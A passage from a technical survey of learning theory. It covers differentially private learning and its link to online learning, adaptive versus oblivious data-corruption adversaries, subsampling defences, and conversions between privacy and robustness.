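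To get privacy, the learner takes on the order of 1/p separate samples, produces a hypothesis from each, and counts how often each hypothesis appears. It adds noise to the counts and publishes only the hypotheses whose noisy count passes a cut-off. Changing one record changes at most one of the hypotheses produced, and a hypothesis that appears only because of that record passes the cut-off with probability at most δ. The learner then uses the exponential mechanism and fresh examples to pick an accurate hypothesis from the short published list.

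The equivalence also implies that any class with a weakly private learner has a more strongly private one. If one learner for the class achieves ε = 0.1 with δ of order 1/(n² log n), then another achieves a δ that shrinks exponentially in n. Bun and colleagues prove that the second learner exists but give no procedure for converting the first into it.

Global stability is closely related to replicability, the stability requirement mentioned earlier in connection with parity functions. A replicable learner is globally stable for typical choices of its internal random bits. *Private List Learnability vs. Online List Learnability* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers that connect private learning to replicability and other forms of stability.

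A private learner can also work online, publishing a new hypothesis after each of T examples. Its number of mistakes must then grow at least as fast as log T, whereas without privacy a learner can keep it to at most L, the Littlestone dimension of the class. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) gives a private learner that makes about L^9.5 · log T mistakes when the adversary fixes all the examples in advance. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) also achieves order log T when the adversary reacts to the published hypotheses, but its bound is doubly exponential in L.

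### From doubly exponential to nearly linear

The first private learner for all classes with finite L needed a sample size doubly exponential in L. Ghazi, Golowich, Kumar and Manurangsi reduced this to about L⁶ in 2021, and Lyu reduced it further to about L⁵. Lyu also improved the dependence on the error from 1/α² to 1/α.

Both of these learners divide the examples into groups and keep, for each group, the rules that make few mistakes on it. If the groups lead the Standard Optimal Algorithm to the same hypothesis, the learner can publish that hypothesis privately. If two groups whose rules have the same Littlestone dimension lead to different predictions for some input, then fixing that input's label to either value lowers the Littlestone dimension of the rules they share. Such a reduction can happen only L times.

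In October 2026, Moran and Yan reduced the bound to order L log L. The table leaves out constants, further logarithmic factors and the dependence on α, β, ε and δ.

| Learner | Growth with L | Value at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bun and colleagues | About 2^(2^L) | A number with over 300,000 digits |
| Ghazi, Golowich, Kumar and Manurangsi | L⁶ | 64 million |
| Lyu | L⁵ | 3.2 million |
| Moran and Yan | L ln L | 60 |

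Moran and Yan's method, the structural exponential mechanism, is easiest to understand on linear subspaces. Inputs are vectors, and each rule gives label 1 to the vectors in some subspace of dimension at most k. For this class, v and L both equal k. Over the real numbers there are infinitely many subspaces, so the ordinary exponential mechanism has no finite list to choose from. The structural mechanism builds a finite list from the data, consisting of the subspaces of dimension at most k that are spanned by subsets of the positive examples.

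A list that depends on the data endangers privacy, because a candidate may exist only thanks to one person's record. The mechanism therefore penalizes dimension. It picks a subspace V that contains q(V) of the positive examples with probability proportional to

e^((ε/2) · (q(V) − λ · dim V)), where λ = 1 + (2/ε) · ln(8/δ).

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), λ is about 65, so an extra dimension is worth adding only if it captures at least 65 more examples.

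Suppose deleting a record u removes the candidate V. The other examples in V then span a subspace W with one dimension less, which is still a candidate and contains every example in V except u. V therefore had at most one more example than W but was penalized for an extra dimension, so its weight was at most δ/8 times that of W. Each W corresponds to at most one removed candidate, the span of W and u, so the removed candidates have a total probability below δ. For the remaining candidates, q changes by at most one, and the usual argument for the exponential mechanism applies. Replacing a record is a deletion followed by an addition, which changes only the constants.

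The choice is also accurate. With clean labels, every candidate lies inside the true subspace, so the learner never labels a negative input as positive. It can only miss positive examples, and out of m of them it misses at most

(2/ε) · [k ln(16/δ) + k ln(em/k) + ln(1/β)]

with probability at least 1 − β. With k = 10, m = 100,000, β = 0.01 and the same privacy parameters, that is about 1,100 examples, or 1.1%. The number of coordinates in a vector does not matter.

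For a general class, Moran and Yan replace dimension with an abstract rank. A hypothesis has high rank if the rules that agree with it on any small set of inputs still have a large Littlestone dimension. More candidates can disappear at once than for subspaces, which requires a larger penalty and adds the factor log L. The resulting sample size is of order

(L · log(L/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε).

No bound that depends only on L can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, because some classes have v = L and need order L examples even without privacy. The learner may take a very long time to run. Moran and Yan say they derived the algorithms and proofs by interacting with ChatGPT Pro, after choosing the strategy and formulating the mechanism themselves. The preprint is too recent for others to have checked it much.

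### The log-star question

For thresholds, a bound of order L log L is far too high. On N = 2^20 points, L is 20, while the number of examples a private learner needs grows like log* N. The best general lower bound is of order v + log* L. The log-star question, which Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia posed again in 2026, is whether a number of examples polynomial in v and log* L is always enough for fixed α, β, ε and δ. Yan's private learner uses about log* L examples for every class with v = 1, but the general question is open.

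Dharangutte and Sanyal proved that no formula in v and L alone can give the number of records a private learner needs, even up to logarithmic factors. They compare two classes with the same v and L. The first can be pictured as v machines, each with its own failure threshold, and records that state which machine they come from. The learner has to find all v thresholds, which takes about v · log*(L/v) records. In the second class, the true rule involves only one component at a time, and the learner needs about v + log* L records. When v = log* L, these two numbers differ by a factor of about log* L. Both are still polynomial in v and log* L, so the result leaves open whether such a bound holds for every class.

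The proof that sample requirements add up also raises the lower bounds for familiar classes. For boxes defined by d measurements with N possible values each, the lower bound rises from order d + log* N to order d · log* N, which matches the best known learner up to logarithmic factors. For halfspaces on the same grid, the lower bound is also d · log* N, but the best known learner needs about d^2.5 · log* N examples.

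### Separations in computing time

The equivalence between private and online learning concerns the number of examples and mistakes. Under standard or plausible cryptographic assumptions, neither direction preserves computational efficiency in general.

Bun and Zhandry showed in 2016 that requiring privacy can by itself make an easy learning problem intractable. They assumed a strong form of order-revealing encryption, which lets anyone compare two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In their class, each input is an encrypted number, and each rule labels inputs by comparing the hidden number with a threshold. An ordinary learner can output an encrypted example near the threshold and compare new inputs with it. A private learner must not reveal an example this way and cannot efficiently find a substitute.

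In 2020, Bun proved, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), that some class has an efficient learner with pure privacy but no efficient online learner that makes at most polynomially many mistakes. In 2024, Bun, Cohen and Desai proved a separation in the other direction, giving a class that has a polynomial-time online learner with polynomially many mistakes but no polynomial-time private learner. Their result requires much stronger assumptions, roughly those from which cryptographers can build indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that equivalent ones look alike.

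### Lists of labels

A k-list learner gives k possible labels for each input and makes a mistake only if the true label is not among them. When k = 1 and there are finitely many possible labels, a class is privately learnable exactly when it is online learnable. Hanneke and colleagues proved that this equivalence fails for every k ≥ 2, because some classes are online learnable but not privately learnable by k-list learners.

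The example by Hanneke and colleagues for k = 2 uses rules that assign each whole number a label of 0, 1 or 2, with the label never decreasing as the number grows. An online learner can first answer "0 or 2" for every input, which is wrong only when some number x has label 1. After that mistake, it answers "0 or 1" below x and "1 or 2" from x upwards, and never errs again. A private learner, however, needs at least order log* N examples on N numbers. Hanneke and colleagues prove this bound using Ramsey's theorem, much as Alon and colleagues did for thresholds.

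Private list learnability still implies online list learnability. Hanneke and colleagues proved this by extending a method from *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) that works directly with mistake trees instead of looking for thresholds inside them. The 2024 paper used the method for classes whose rules are undefined on some inputs. Such a class can have no private learner even if it lacks long sequences of thresholds. A class can have a private list learner only if two dimensions are finite, one based on mistake trees and the other on monotone rules like those in the example. It is not known whether this condition is also sufficient.

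## Adversaries that see the sample before corrupting it

A nasty adversary, unlike a malicious one, sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which examples to replace. Seeing the sample helps the adversary little, because a learner can collect more data than it needs and use a random subset. Choosing which examples to replace can help the adversary a lot when the distribution is fixed.

Comparing the nasty adversary with an oblivious one that otherwise has the same powers isolates the effect of seeing the sample. The oblivious adversary chooses a distribution D′ that gives every event a probability within η of its probability under the clean distribution of labelled examples, and the learner receives n independent draws from D′. The nasty adversary is at least as strong because it can imitate the oblivious one, apart from small fluctuations in the number of changes, by changing each example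 at random with suitable probabilities.

### A test that an informed adversary can fool

In 2022, Blanc and colleagues gave an example of an algorithm for which it matters whether the adversary sees the sample. The data are tosses of a fair coin, and the algorithm accepts if the number of ones is divisible by 100. With 10,000 tosses, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 50, so the algorithm accepts with probability close to 1%. An oblivious adversary with η = 0.05 can change the probability of a one to anything between 0.45 and 0.55. The count still spreads over more than a hundred values, and the acceptance probability stays between 0.98% and 1.02%.

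An adaptive adversary counts the ones before changing any tosses. It can always reach a multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 tosses, well within its budget of 500, so it can make the algorithm accept every time. It can also make the algorithm reject every time by changing at most one toss.

An algorithm succeeds against an oblivious adversary if, for every permitted D′, it works on most samples. To succeed against an adaptive adversary, it must, for most clean samples, work under every permitted corruption of the sample.

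### Why averages give nothing away

No statistical query (SQ) algorithm could run the divisibility test, because changing one toss in 10,000 barely changes an average. Blanc and colleagues proved that SQ algorithms behave almost the same against both adversaries, for every standard kind of corruption. The algorithm needs no modification, as long as each query is answered with the average over the corrupted sample, rounded to the nearest multiple of the tolerance τ.

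The proof must show that some single D′ that an oblivious adversary could have chosen is consistent with all the answers to within τ. Consider first one query with values between −1 and 1, under nasty noise. For each clean sample, let f be the highest average that the adversary can give the query by corrupting that sample. Replacing one clean example changes f by at most 2/n, so f is almost always close to its mean. The mean is no higher than an oblivious adversary can achieve, because an example picked at random from a sample that the adaptive adversary has corrupted has a distribution that is itself a permitted D′. Seeing the sample therefore lets the adversary raise the query's average by only a small fluctuation.

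With forty queries, an adaptive adversary might try to produce a combination of answers that no single D′ fits. A duality argument reduces this case to the previous one. The forty answers form a point in forty-dimensional space, and the points within τ of it in every coordinate form a box. The combinations of averages that an oblivious adversary can produce form a convex set, because a mixture of two permitted corruptions is also permitted. If no D′ fits the answers, the box and the convex set do not overlap, so a hyperplane separates them.

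We combine the forty queries into one, using that hyperplane's coefficients as weights, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. The combined query's average is at most some number T under every permitted D′. Rounding moved each answer by at most τ/2, so the corrupted sample's averages lie well inside the box, and the combined query's average on that sample is at least T + τ/2. By the argument for one query, this happens with probability at most e^(−τ²n/8).

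That bound is for one list of answers. With τ = 0.025, each answer has 81 possible values, so there are 81^40 possible lists, and about 2.3 million examples keep the probability of failure across all of them below 1%. The same rounding method needs a sample of the same order when nobody corrupts the data. As far as Blanc and colleagues knew in 2022, every algorithm that researchers had proved robust to adversarial noise could run on statistical queries.

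### Using a random part of the data

Algorithms that depend on individual examples need another defence. The subsampling filter collects m examples, lets the adversary corrupt them, and runs the original algorithm on n of them chosen at random. For the divisibility test, suppose m is a million and n is 10,000. The adversary can still fix the total number of ones among the million, but the number among the chosen 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 50 whatever it does, so the acceptance probability returns to about 1%.

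Blanc and colleagues proved that this works for every algorithm under additive contamination. A sample of order n⁴ · log N/γ² is enough, where N is the number of possible examples and γ is the permitted difference between the algorithm's behaviour against the two adversaries. The factor log N arises because an oblivious adversary can do almost as well using only outliers drawn uniformly from a list of n²/γ examples. There are at most N^(n²/γ) such lists, and the sample size depends on the logarithm of that number.

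Deng and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that the problem also arises outside contrived tests. They studied a feature-selection method based on the Lasso, a standard form of linear regression. The method succeeds against an oblivious adversary but often selects the wrong features if an adversary adds data after seeing the sample. The theorem for additive contamination implies that subsampling the data first would fix this.

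Subsampling is also close to the best possible defence. For a fixed γ, if any algorithm with m examples can match the original algorithm's behaviour in this way, then subsampling from order m² examples can too. The proof uses the fact that a small random subset of a very large sample looks almost exactly like fresh data. An adaptive adversary facing the subsampling algorithm is in effect an oblivious adversary whose clean distribution is uniform over the large sample.

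### All kinds of corruption

Blanc and Valiant extended the equivalence to every kind of corruption that their system of weights can describe. Let k be the largest number of versions of one example, including the original, from which the adversary may choose. Subsampling n examples from

m of order n⁴(ln k)²/γ⁴

is enough. The guarantee covers every yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output. The highest probability of a "yes" that an adaptive adversary can force on the subsampling algorithm is within γ of the highest that an oblivious adversary can force on the original. For a learner, the test can be whether the hypothesis has error above α, so the probability of failure rises by at most γ.

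When the adversary may change only labels, k is 2 because each label either stays or flips, so the sample size does not depend on the inputs. This makes agnostic learning, where the labels come from a fixed distribution, equivalent to nasty label noise, where an adversary edits a fraction η of the labels after reading the sample. Many papers on agnostic learning had already used such an adversary to motivate their model. The 2022 theorem had established the equivalence for SQ algorithms without subsampling.

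If the adversary may replace whole examples, k is the number of possible examples, so ln k is about 70 for inputs of 100 bits plus a label. The required sample sizes are polynomial but very large. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, the formula gives 5 × 10^19 examples for label noise and 5 × 10^23 for nasty noise on 100-bit inputs.

Blanc and Valiant show why the theorem can't be proved in the obvious way, by finding for each adaptive adversary one oblivious adversary that produces the same subsamples. If the data are fair coin tosses and η = 1/2, an adaptive adversary can flip every toss that shows the rarer face, so that the sample is all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. Two tosses from that sample always agree, yet each face appears half the time, which is impossible for independent draws from a single distribution.

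A mixture of two oblivious adversaries, one that always produces zeros and one that always produces ones, can imitate this adaptive adversary. The main lemma in the proof is that for every adaptive adversary, some mixture of oblivious adversaries imitates it to within γ. This is enough because a mixture cannot do better than the best oblivious adversary in it.

To find the mixture, the proof reveals j randomly chosen examples from the corrupted sample and treats each possible outcome as a separate case. In the coin example, revealing one toss determines all the others. In general, the pinning lemma, found independently in statistical physics and optimization, shows that revealing a few values makes most small groups of the remaining ones nearly independent. For groups of n examples, this takes j of order n² ln k/γ².

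Revealing too much also causes a problem. If j were equal to m, each case would be a single sample, and when the clean distribution is spread over very many inputs, no oblivious adversary is allowed to concentrate it on so few. There are effectively about k^j cases, and each is on average within about n · √(j ln k/m) of a permitted corruption. Requiring this distance to be at most γ, with the value of j just given, produces the formula for m.

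### What the extra data are for

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable, as the problem of estimating the number of equally likely values shows. Suppose a distribution is uniform over an unknown set of either 100,000 or a million numbers. A sample of 5,000 draws contains about 125 repeated pairs in the first case and 12 in the second, so the number of repeats distinguishes the two cases. An oblivious adversary who deletes 5% of the distribution changes the expected number of repeats by only about 5%. An adaptive adversary may delete 5% of the sample, or 250 draws, enough to remove every repeat in either case.

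The repeats outnumber the deletions only when the sample is larger than about 2η times the size of the set. Blanc and Valiant prove that, up to logarithmic factors, estimating the size of a set of up to N numbers takes √N draws against oblivious deletion and N against adaptive deletion. They also cite a 2023 result by Canonne and colleagues on testing whether a high-dimensional Gaussian has mean zero. For suitable parameters, n examples are enough when the additive contamination is oblivious, but the test needs about n^(4/3) when it is adaptive.

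The gap can be infinite when there are infinitely many possible examples. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) studies learners that estimate a distribution instead of a rule. In a simplified version of its construction, 90% of draws are blank, 9.9% are random members of a finite set B of whole numbers, and 0.1% identify B exactly. With clean data, a learner needs only one draw that identifies B, and about 4,600 draws will include one with probability 99%.

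Now suppose B is enormous, and let B′ be a random subset of B, much smaller than B but still large enough that no member is likely to appear twice in the sample. If the true set is B, an adaptive adversary looks at the members drawn, picks a random B′ that contains them all, and adds statements that the set is B′. If the true set is B′, it adds statements that the set is B. Either way, the learner sees both statements and a list of numbers that belong to both sets. An oblivious adversary would have to choose B′ before the sample was drawn, and nearly all the numbers drawn from B would fall outside it.

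The two distributions differ by about 0.1, so any estimate is off by about 0.05 for at least one of them, although the adversary adds only about 0.1% of the data. Other choices of the percentages make the ratio of error to added data arbitrarily large. Larger samples don't help, since the class contains sets of every finite size. Yet Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2023 that every class of distributions learnable from clean data is also learnable under oblivious additive contamination, with an error of at most a constant times η. Blanc and Valiant cite this separation alongside their own theorem in the October 2026 revision of their paper. The separation is consistent with their theorem because ln k is infinite here.

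Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived". Nothing similar can happen in PAC learning if computing time is ignored, because empirical risk minimization (ERM) has error of about 2η against the nasty adversary for every class of finite VC dimension, even on infinite domains.

### From malicious to nasty noise

Whether efficient learners can do equally well is a harder question, because a nasty adversary also removes clean examples of its choice. In their 2026 comparison of the two models, Blanc and colleagues proved that this hardly matters for distribution-free learning. If a polynomial-time algorithm learns a class to error α under malicious noise at rate η, another learns it under nasty noise at the same rate to error about

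α(1 − η) + η.

For η = 0.10, the formula turns the best deterministic error under malicious noise, 0.111, into 0.20, the best under nasty noise. The proof goes through a chain of intermediate models:

1. A malicious adversary can draw all its false examples from one fixed distribution. A learner that withstands malicious noise therefore also withstands oblivious additive contamination.
2. The next adversary chooses any D′ within η of the clean distribution. It does so by removing a fraction η of the clean distribution and adding a fraction η of its own. What remains after the removal is still correctly labelled, only with a different distribution of inputs, and a distribution-free learner must cope with that too. Its error on the remaining part is at most α. It may be wrong on everything removed, which gives α(1 − η) + η.
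3. Subsampling extends the guarantee to an adversary who sees m clean examples and replaces exactly ηm of them, rounded down.
4. Under standard nasty noise, the number of replacements is random with mean ηm. On average, the surplus over ηm is at most about √m, so a random subsample of n examples includes any of the surplus with probability at most about n/√m. For n = 1,000 and m = 10^12, that is one in a thousand.

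In the second step, removing records no longer counts as a separate power. For example, an adversary who deletes all temperature records between 0.50 and 0.55 produces the same data as a distribution that never generates such temperatures.

Servedio showed in 2003 how boosting can turn a learner that only slightly beats guessing under malicious noise into an accurate one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ηα. The equivalence implies that there is also an accurate learner that tolerates nasty noise at a rate of that order.

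### Why a holdout set is not enough

Subsampling adds γ to the probability of failure, and the sample size it requires grows with 1/γ⁴. Reducing γ to one in a million would multiply the sample size by 10^24. With clean data, training on several batches and keeping the hypothesis that does best on a holdout set reduces the probability of failure with far fewer examples. Blanc and colleagues found that this method can fail completely under nasty noise, because the adversary sees the batches and the holdout set together.

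In the counterexample, the class has only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0". The ordinary inputs are all equally likely, and there are a hundred times as many of them as examples in the whole data set. Special inputs have probability 0 under D, and each encodes a list of ordinary inputs. The learner finds the majority label in its batch and usually outputs the rule that always gives this label, which is correct. But with a probability of, say, about 5%, it looks for a special input in its batch and gives the majority label only to the inputs on the special input's list, and the opposite label to all others.

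The adversary replaces some examples with a correctly labeled special input that lists every ordinary input in the training and holdout sets. A bad hypothesis then makes no mistakes on the holdout set, although it is wrong on at least 99% of new inputs. Holdout testing cannot distinguish it from a good hypothesis, so the learner still ends up with a bad one about 5% of the time. Using more batches or a larger holdout set does not change this.

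The remedy is to skip the selection. The learner shuffles the data, divides them into batches, and trains a hypothesis on each. For each new input, it picks one of these hypotheses at random and uses its label. The resulting error is the average error of the hypotheses. In the example, this is about 5% almost every time, whereas selection gave no error 95% of the time and a very large error otherwise.

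The adversary could still coordinate its corruptions across batches, so the proof must show that coordination helps it little. Suppose that with some small probability β it could make the average error much too large. Conditioning on that event hardly changes the distribution of a randomly chosen clean batch. With 10,000 batches and β equal to one in a million, the probability of any property of the batch changes by at most 0.026. The same holds for the number of corrupted examples in the batch. The adversary could therefore raise the expected error on a single batch almost as much, but the original learner's guarantee rules this out.

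The method needs on the order of ln(1/β)/a² batches to add at most a to the error, and its final hypothesis is randomized. Blanc and colleagues also give a deterministic version of the malicious-to-nasty conversion, but its sample size grows polynomially in 1/β instead of logarithmically. It is not known whether one learner can combine the advantages of both.

### A known distribution

The argument about removal fails when the learner only has to succeed for one distribution, because removing examples changes the distribution to one the learner wasn't designed for. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap between malicious and nasty noise can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. For every constant r, they construct a class that a polynomial-time algorithm learns to high accuracy under uniform inputs with malicious noise at some rate η. With nasty noise at rate η/r, no polynomial-time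 algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on this class.

Each rule in the class hides a codeword, a string of bits with few ones. On some inputs, the labels give the codeword's bits, each repeated many times. On the rest, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. The key depends on the codeword and a short extra string that the learner can find by trying every possibility.

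The nasty adversary changes every 1 in the spelled-out codeword to 0. If, for example, 1% of the bits are ones and half the inputs spell out the codeword, the adversary changes only 0.5% of the examples. The learner then sees all zeros whatever the codeword was, so it cannot predict the labels on the other inputs.

A malicious adversary cannot remove the true examples of a 1. It can add examples that contradict them, but a contradiction reveals tampering, so the learner treats that bit as erased. Even with a large fraction of the bits erased, the code allows an efficient algorithm to produce a short list of possible codewords. The learner tries each one on the pseudorandom part and keeps the one that fits.

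This trick would not help a distribution-free learner. D could give probability 0 to the inputs that spell out the ones, and a malicious adversary could then supply those inputs with label 0. The resulting data would look just like the data the nasty adversary produces.

### Learners that ignore contradictions

The learner for this class gains its advantage by detecting contradictions, which are inputs that appear in the sample with both labels. Many learners ignore contradictions, so adding the same input once with each label never changes their output. This is true of ERM, ties aside, because every rule is wrong on exactly one of the two examples. It is also true of correlational SQ learners, because the two examples contribute g(x) and −g(x) to any average of g(x)y, and these cancel.

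Blanc and colleagues show that, for such learners, the gap in tolerable noise rate under a fixed distribution is at most a factor of two. If an efficient learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner reaches nearly the same error under nasty noise whose rate is below η/2 by a fixed proportion.

This is because two added examples can have the same effect as one replacement. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 50 examples. A malicious adversary with 100 false examples can use 50 to contradict the examples that the nasty adversary would have removed, and the other 50 to insert the same replacements. After the contradictory pairs cancel, the learner is left with the nasty adversary's sample. This requires a malicious adversary that sees the whole sample, so the proof uses subsampling again to show that an ordinary malicious adversary is effectively no weaker.

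The factor of two cannot be improved if one-way functions exist. A malicious adversary needs two false examples to turn a true 1 into an apparent 0, one to cancel the true example and one to replace it, while a nasty adversary needs only one. Blanc and colleagues use this difference to build a class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at rate η by a learner that ignores contradictions, but is not efficiently learnable under nasty noise at any rate a constant factor above η/2. They leave open whether taking contradictions into account ever helps on a class that was not designed for the purpose.

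### Keeping the data set secret

Blanc and Valiant interpret their equivalence as showing that hiding the data set from an attacker reduces the amount of data a learner needs at most polynomially. If the learner subsamples from a large enough sample, an attacker who has read every record can do hardly more damage than one who has read none. The oblivious attacker in this comparison still knows the clean distribution and the learning algorithm, so the theorem does not cover what the learner would gain by hiding those.

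The learner's random selection of examples does have to stay secret until the attack is over. An attacker who knew it in advance could adjust the number of ones in the selected tosses and defeat the divisibility test as before.

The saving from secrecy may still matter when the data set is limited. Suppose a learner has a million records, the attacker may change only labels, and γ is 0.1. If we ignore the constant, the general theorem justifies a subsample of only about four records. An SQ learner can use all its data. The forty-query calculation required 2.3 million records, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker has read them all.

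## Turning privacy into robustness and robustness into privacy

A private learner loses its protection gradually as an attacker changes more records, so it always has some robustness. A general method can make a robust algorithm private, but its conditions exclude some problems, including learning thresholds on an infinite line.

### How the protection runs out

Suppose an ε-private learner fails with probability β on clean data, where failing means outputting a hypothesis with error above α. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, and the bad hypotheses are one such set. Each further change can multiply it by e^ε again, so after k changes the learner fails with probability at most

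e^(kε) · β.

This is the group privacy bound. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10^(−6), it is about 0.00015 after 50 changes, 0.022 after 100, and 0.98 after 138. With more changes it exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

The bound applies to every clean sample separately, so it holds even if the adversary reads the whole sample before choosing what to change. The learner doesn't need to subsample, but the adversary must not know the learner's random choices. The allowed error α also stays the same, which may seem to contradict the rule that nasty noise at rate η forces an error of 2η on deterministic hypotheses.

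There is no contradiction, because a private learner with a very small β needs a large sample. Take the construction behind the 2η rule, in which the adversary flips half the labels of the one input x* on which two rules disagree, and let x* have probability just above α. Under one of the two rules, the learner then fails with probability at least 1/2. Only about αn/2 records have changed, so e^(εαn/2) · β must be at least about 1/2. This means that n must be at least about

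2 ln(1/(2β))/(εα),

or roughly 5,000 examples for α = 0.05 and the values above. The exponential mechanism's sample size contains a term of the same order, ln(1/β)/(εα), so no private learner can avoid that term.

Under (ε, δ)-privacy, each change can also add δ to the probability of failure. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) bounds the probability of failure after k changes by e^(kε) · (β + kδ). Adding up the contributions exactly gives slightly smaller numbers, shown here for ε = 0.1 and β = 10^(−6).

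| Records changed | Failure bound, pure privacy | Failure bound, δ = 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000003 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 0.00015 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.23 |
| 138 | 0.98 | No guarantee |

With this δ, the guarantee ends at about 115 records, even if β is zero and the data set has a billion records.

### Resisting a constant fraction of corruption

An attacker who controls a fraction η of the data changes ηn records, so the bound becomes e^(εηn) · β. The bound is useful only if β is smaller than e^(−εηn), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With ε = 0.1 and 500 false records among 10,000, β must be below 2 × 10^(−22). With the same fraction of 100,000 records, it must be below about 10^(−217). Under approximate privacy, δ must also be exponentially small, but Georgiev and Hopkins note that in most work δ shrinks only polynomially.

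Without privacy, an algorithm can usually reduce its probability of failure by running repeatedly on the same data. Under differential privacy, each run uses up some of the privacy budget. Even so, Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private algorithms for many statistical problems fail rarely enough to tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the data.

The exponential mechanism is one private learner that does. On clean labels, a rule with error above α makes at least αn/2 mistakes on the sample, except with probability e^(−αn/8). Its weight is then at most e^(−εαn/4). Summing over the class C shows that the learner fails with probability at most

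|C| · (e^(−αn/8) + e^(−εαn/4)).

If η is below α/4 and ε is at most 1/2, this still tends to zero after we multiply it by e^(εηn). The mechanism therefore tolerates nasty noise at any rate below α/4, which is half the limit for deterministic hypotheses. For the hundred-feature conjunctions with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, about 60,000 examples keep the probability of failure below 1% even if 600 of them are false, but the mechanism has to compute a weight for each of 10^30 rules.

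The private parity learner is fast, but its failure probability β is too high for group privacy to help much. The learner needs on the order of d · ln(1/β)/(εα) examples, so with n examples, ln(1/β) is only of order εαn/d, and group privacy covers about αn/d false records. For d = 100 and α = 0.05, that is one record in 2,000, ignoring constants. In learning parity with noise, a tenth of the labels can be false, so the private learner does not solve that problem.

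An exponential-time private learner needs only order (d + ln(1/β))/(εα) examples, so it tolerates corruption at a rate of order α. Georgiev and Hopkins proved that a polynomial-time private learner that outputs parities cannot match this sample size for very small β, unless randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve NP-hard problems. Their proof treats each equation in a system of parity equations as a labelled example. If some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations, the ones it violates act as examples with false labels. A private learner with such a small sample would tolerate those false labels and find such an assignment. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish these systems from ones where no assignment satisfies much more than half the equations.

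Other hardness results for robust algorithms carry over to private ones in the same way. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with d Gaussian inputs. For a fixed accuracy and a constant ε, its private algorithm needs on the order of d² examples, while order d would be enough with unlimited computing time. If a private algorithm's failure probability is exponentially small in the number of examples, it also resists corruption of a constant fraction of them. Efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithms need order d² examples to resist that much corruption, so efficient private SQ algorithms with such a small failure probability also need order d² examples.

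### Making a robust algorithm private

In 2009, Dwork and Lei pointed out the connection between privacy and robustness and gave a general method for making robust estimates private, called propose-test-release. The data holder proposes a limit on how far one changed record can move the estimate, then tests privately whether the limit holds for the data and would still hold if several records changed. If the test passes, the data holder releases the estimate with noise scaled to that limit.

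According to Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, this method gives errors about 1/ε times larger than their own conversion. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found the same conversion. It uses the inverse-sensitivity mechanism, which scores each possible output t by the smallest number s(t) of records that someone would have to change to make the robust algorithm output t. The mechanism then picks t with probability proportional to

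e^(−ε · s(t)/2).

The median is a simple example. Suppose 1,001 temperatures lie at 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1, so the median is 0.5. Moving the median to 0.6 takes 100 changes, because 100 of the 600 temperatures below 0.6 must move above it. With ε = 0.5, the weight of 0.6 is therefore e^(−25). If the possible outputs are the multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, the mechanism stays within 0.012 of the true median about 96% of the time. The Laplace mechanism does much worse. In a data set with 501 zeros and 500 ones, changing one record moves the median from 0 to 1, so the Laplace mechanism must add noise with λ = 2 to every data set.

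The mechanism is private because changing one record changes every s(t) by at most 1, as the exponential mechanism requires. For accuracy, note that the robust algorithm's own output has s(t) = 0 and weight 1. If there are N possible outputs, those that need more than K changes have a total weight of at most N · e^(−εK/2). With probability at least 1 − β, the mechanism therefore picks an output that needs at most

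K = (2/ε) · ln(N/β)

changes. The robust algorithm would return this output on a data set with at most K false records, so its robustness guarantee covers the output.

When temperatures have 20 binary digits, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.01 give K = 74. With 74 false records, ERM returns a threshold that makes at most 148 mistakes on the clean sample, which is 2.5% of a sample of 6,000.

Estimates that can take any real value need a modification, because N is infinite. Asi and colleagues give each output the lowest score found within a small distance ρ of it. If the estimate consists of d numbers and lies within distance R of the origin, the robust algorithm has to withstand

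(2/ε) · (d ln(R/ρ + 1) + ln(1/β))

false records. The private error is then at most four times the robust error, provided that ρ is no larger than the robust error.

Pure privacy thus requires a known bound R on the estimate. Approximate privacy does not need this bound if the robust algorithm satisfies a stronger, worst-case form of robustness. The version by Asi and colleagues first tests privately whether a few changes to the data could move the estimate far. If the data pass this test, it chooses only among outputs that can be reached with few changes to the data.

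Finding s(t) can also be slow, because it can mean searching through every possible way of changing the data. Hopkins and colleagues showed how to avoid this search for some robust algorithms that use sum-of-squares proofs, when the set of possible parameters is convex. Their method learns a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution privately and robustly in polynomial time from order d² examples, while earlier methods with all these properties needed order d^3.5. For d = 100, ignoring other factors, this reduces the sample from 10 million to 10,000.

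For a single bounded parameter, the conversion can achieve the best possible private error up to a constant factor. Group privacy makes an optimal private estimator robust, so the construction can use it as the robust algorithm and return a private estimator that is nearly as accurate. Some robust algorithm therefore leads to an optimal private one. Asi and colleagues conclude that, under mild conditions, the best private error on n records matches the best robust error with about ln(n)/ε false records, up to constants. For 10,000 records and ε = 0.5, that is about 18 false records. The two errors refer to slightly different failure probabilities, both polynomially small in n. For estimates with d components, the argument loses a factor of about d.

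### Why infinite thresholds remain out of reach

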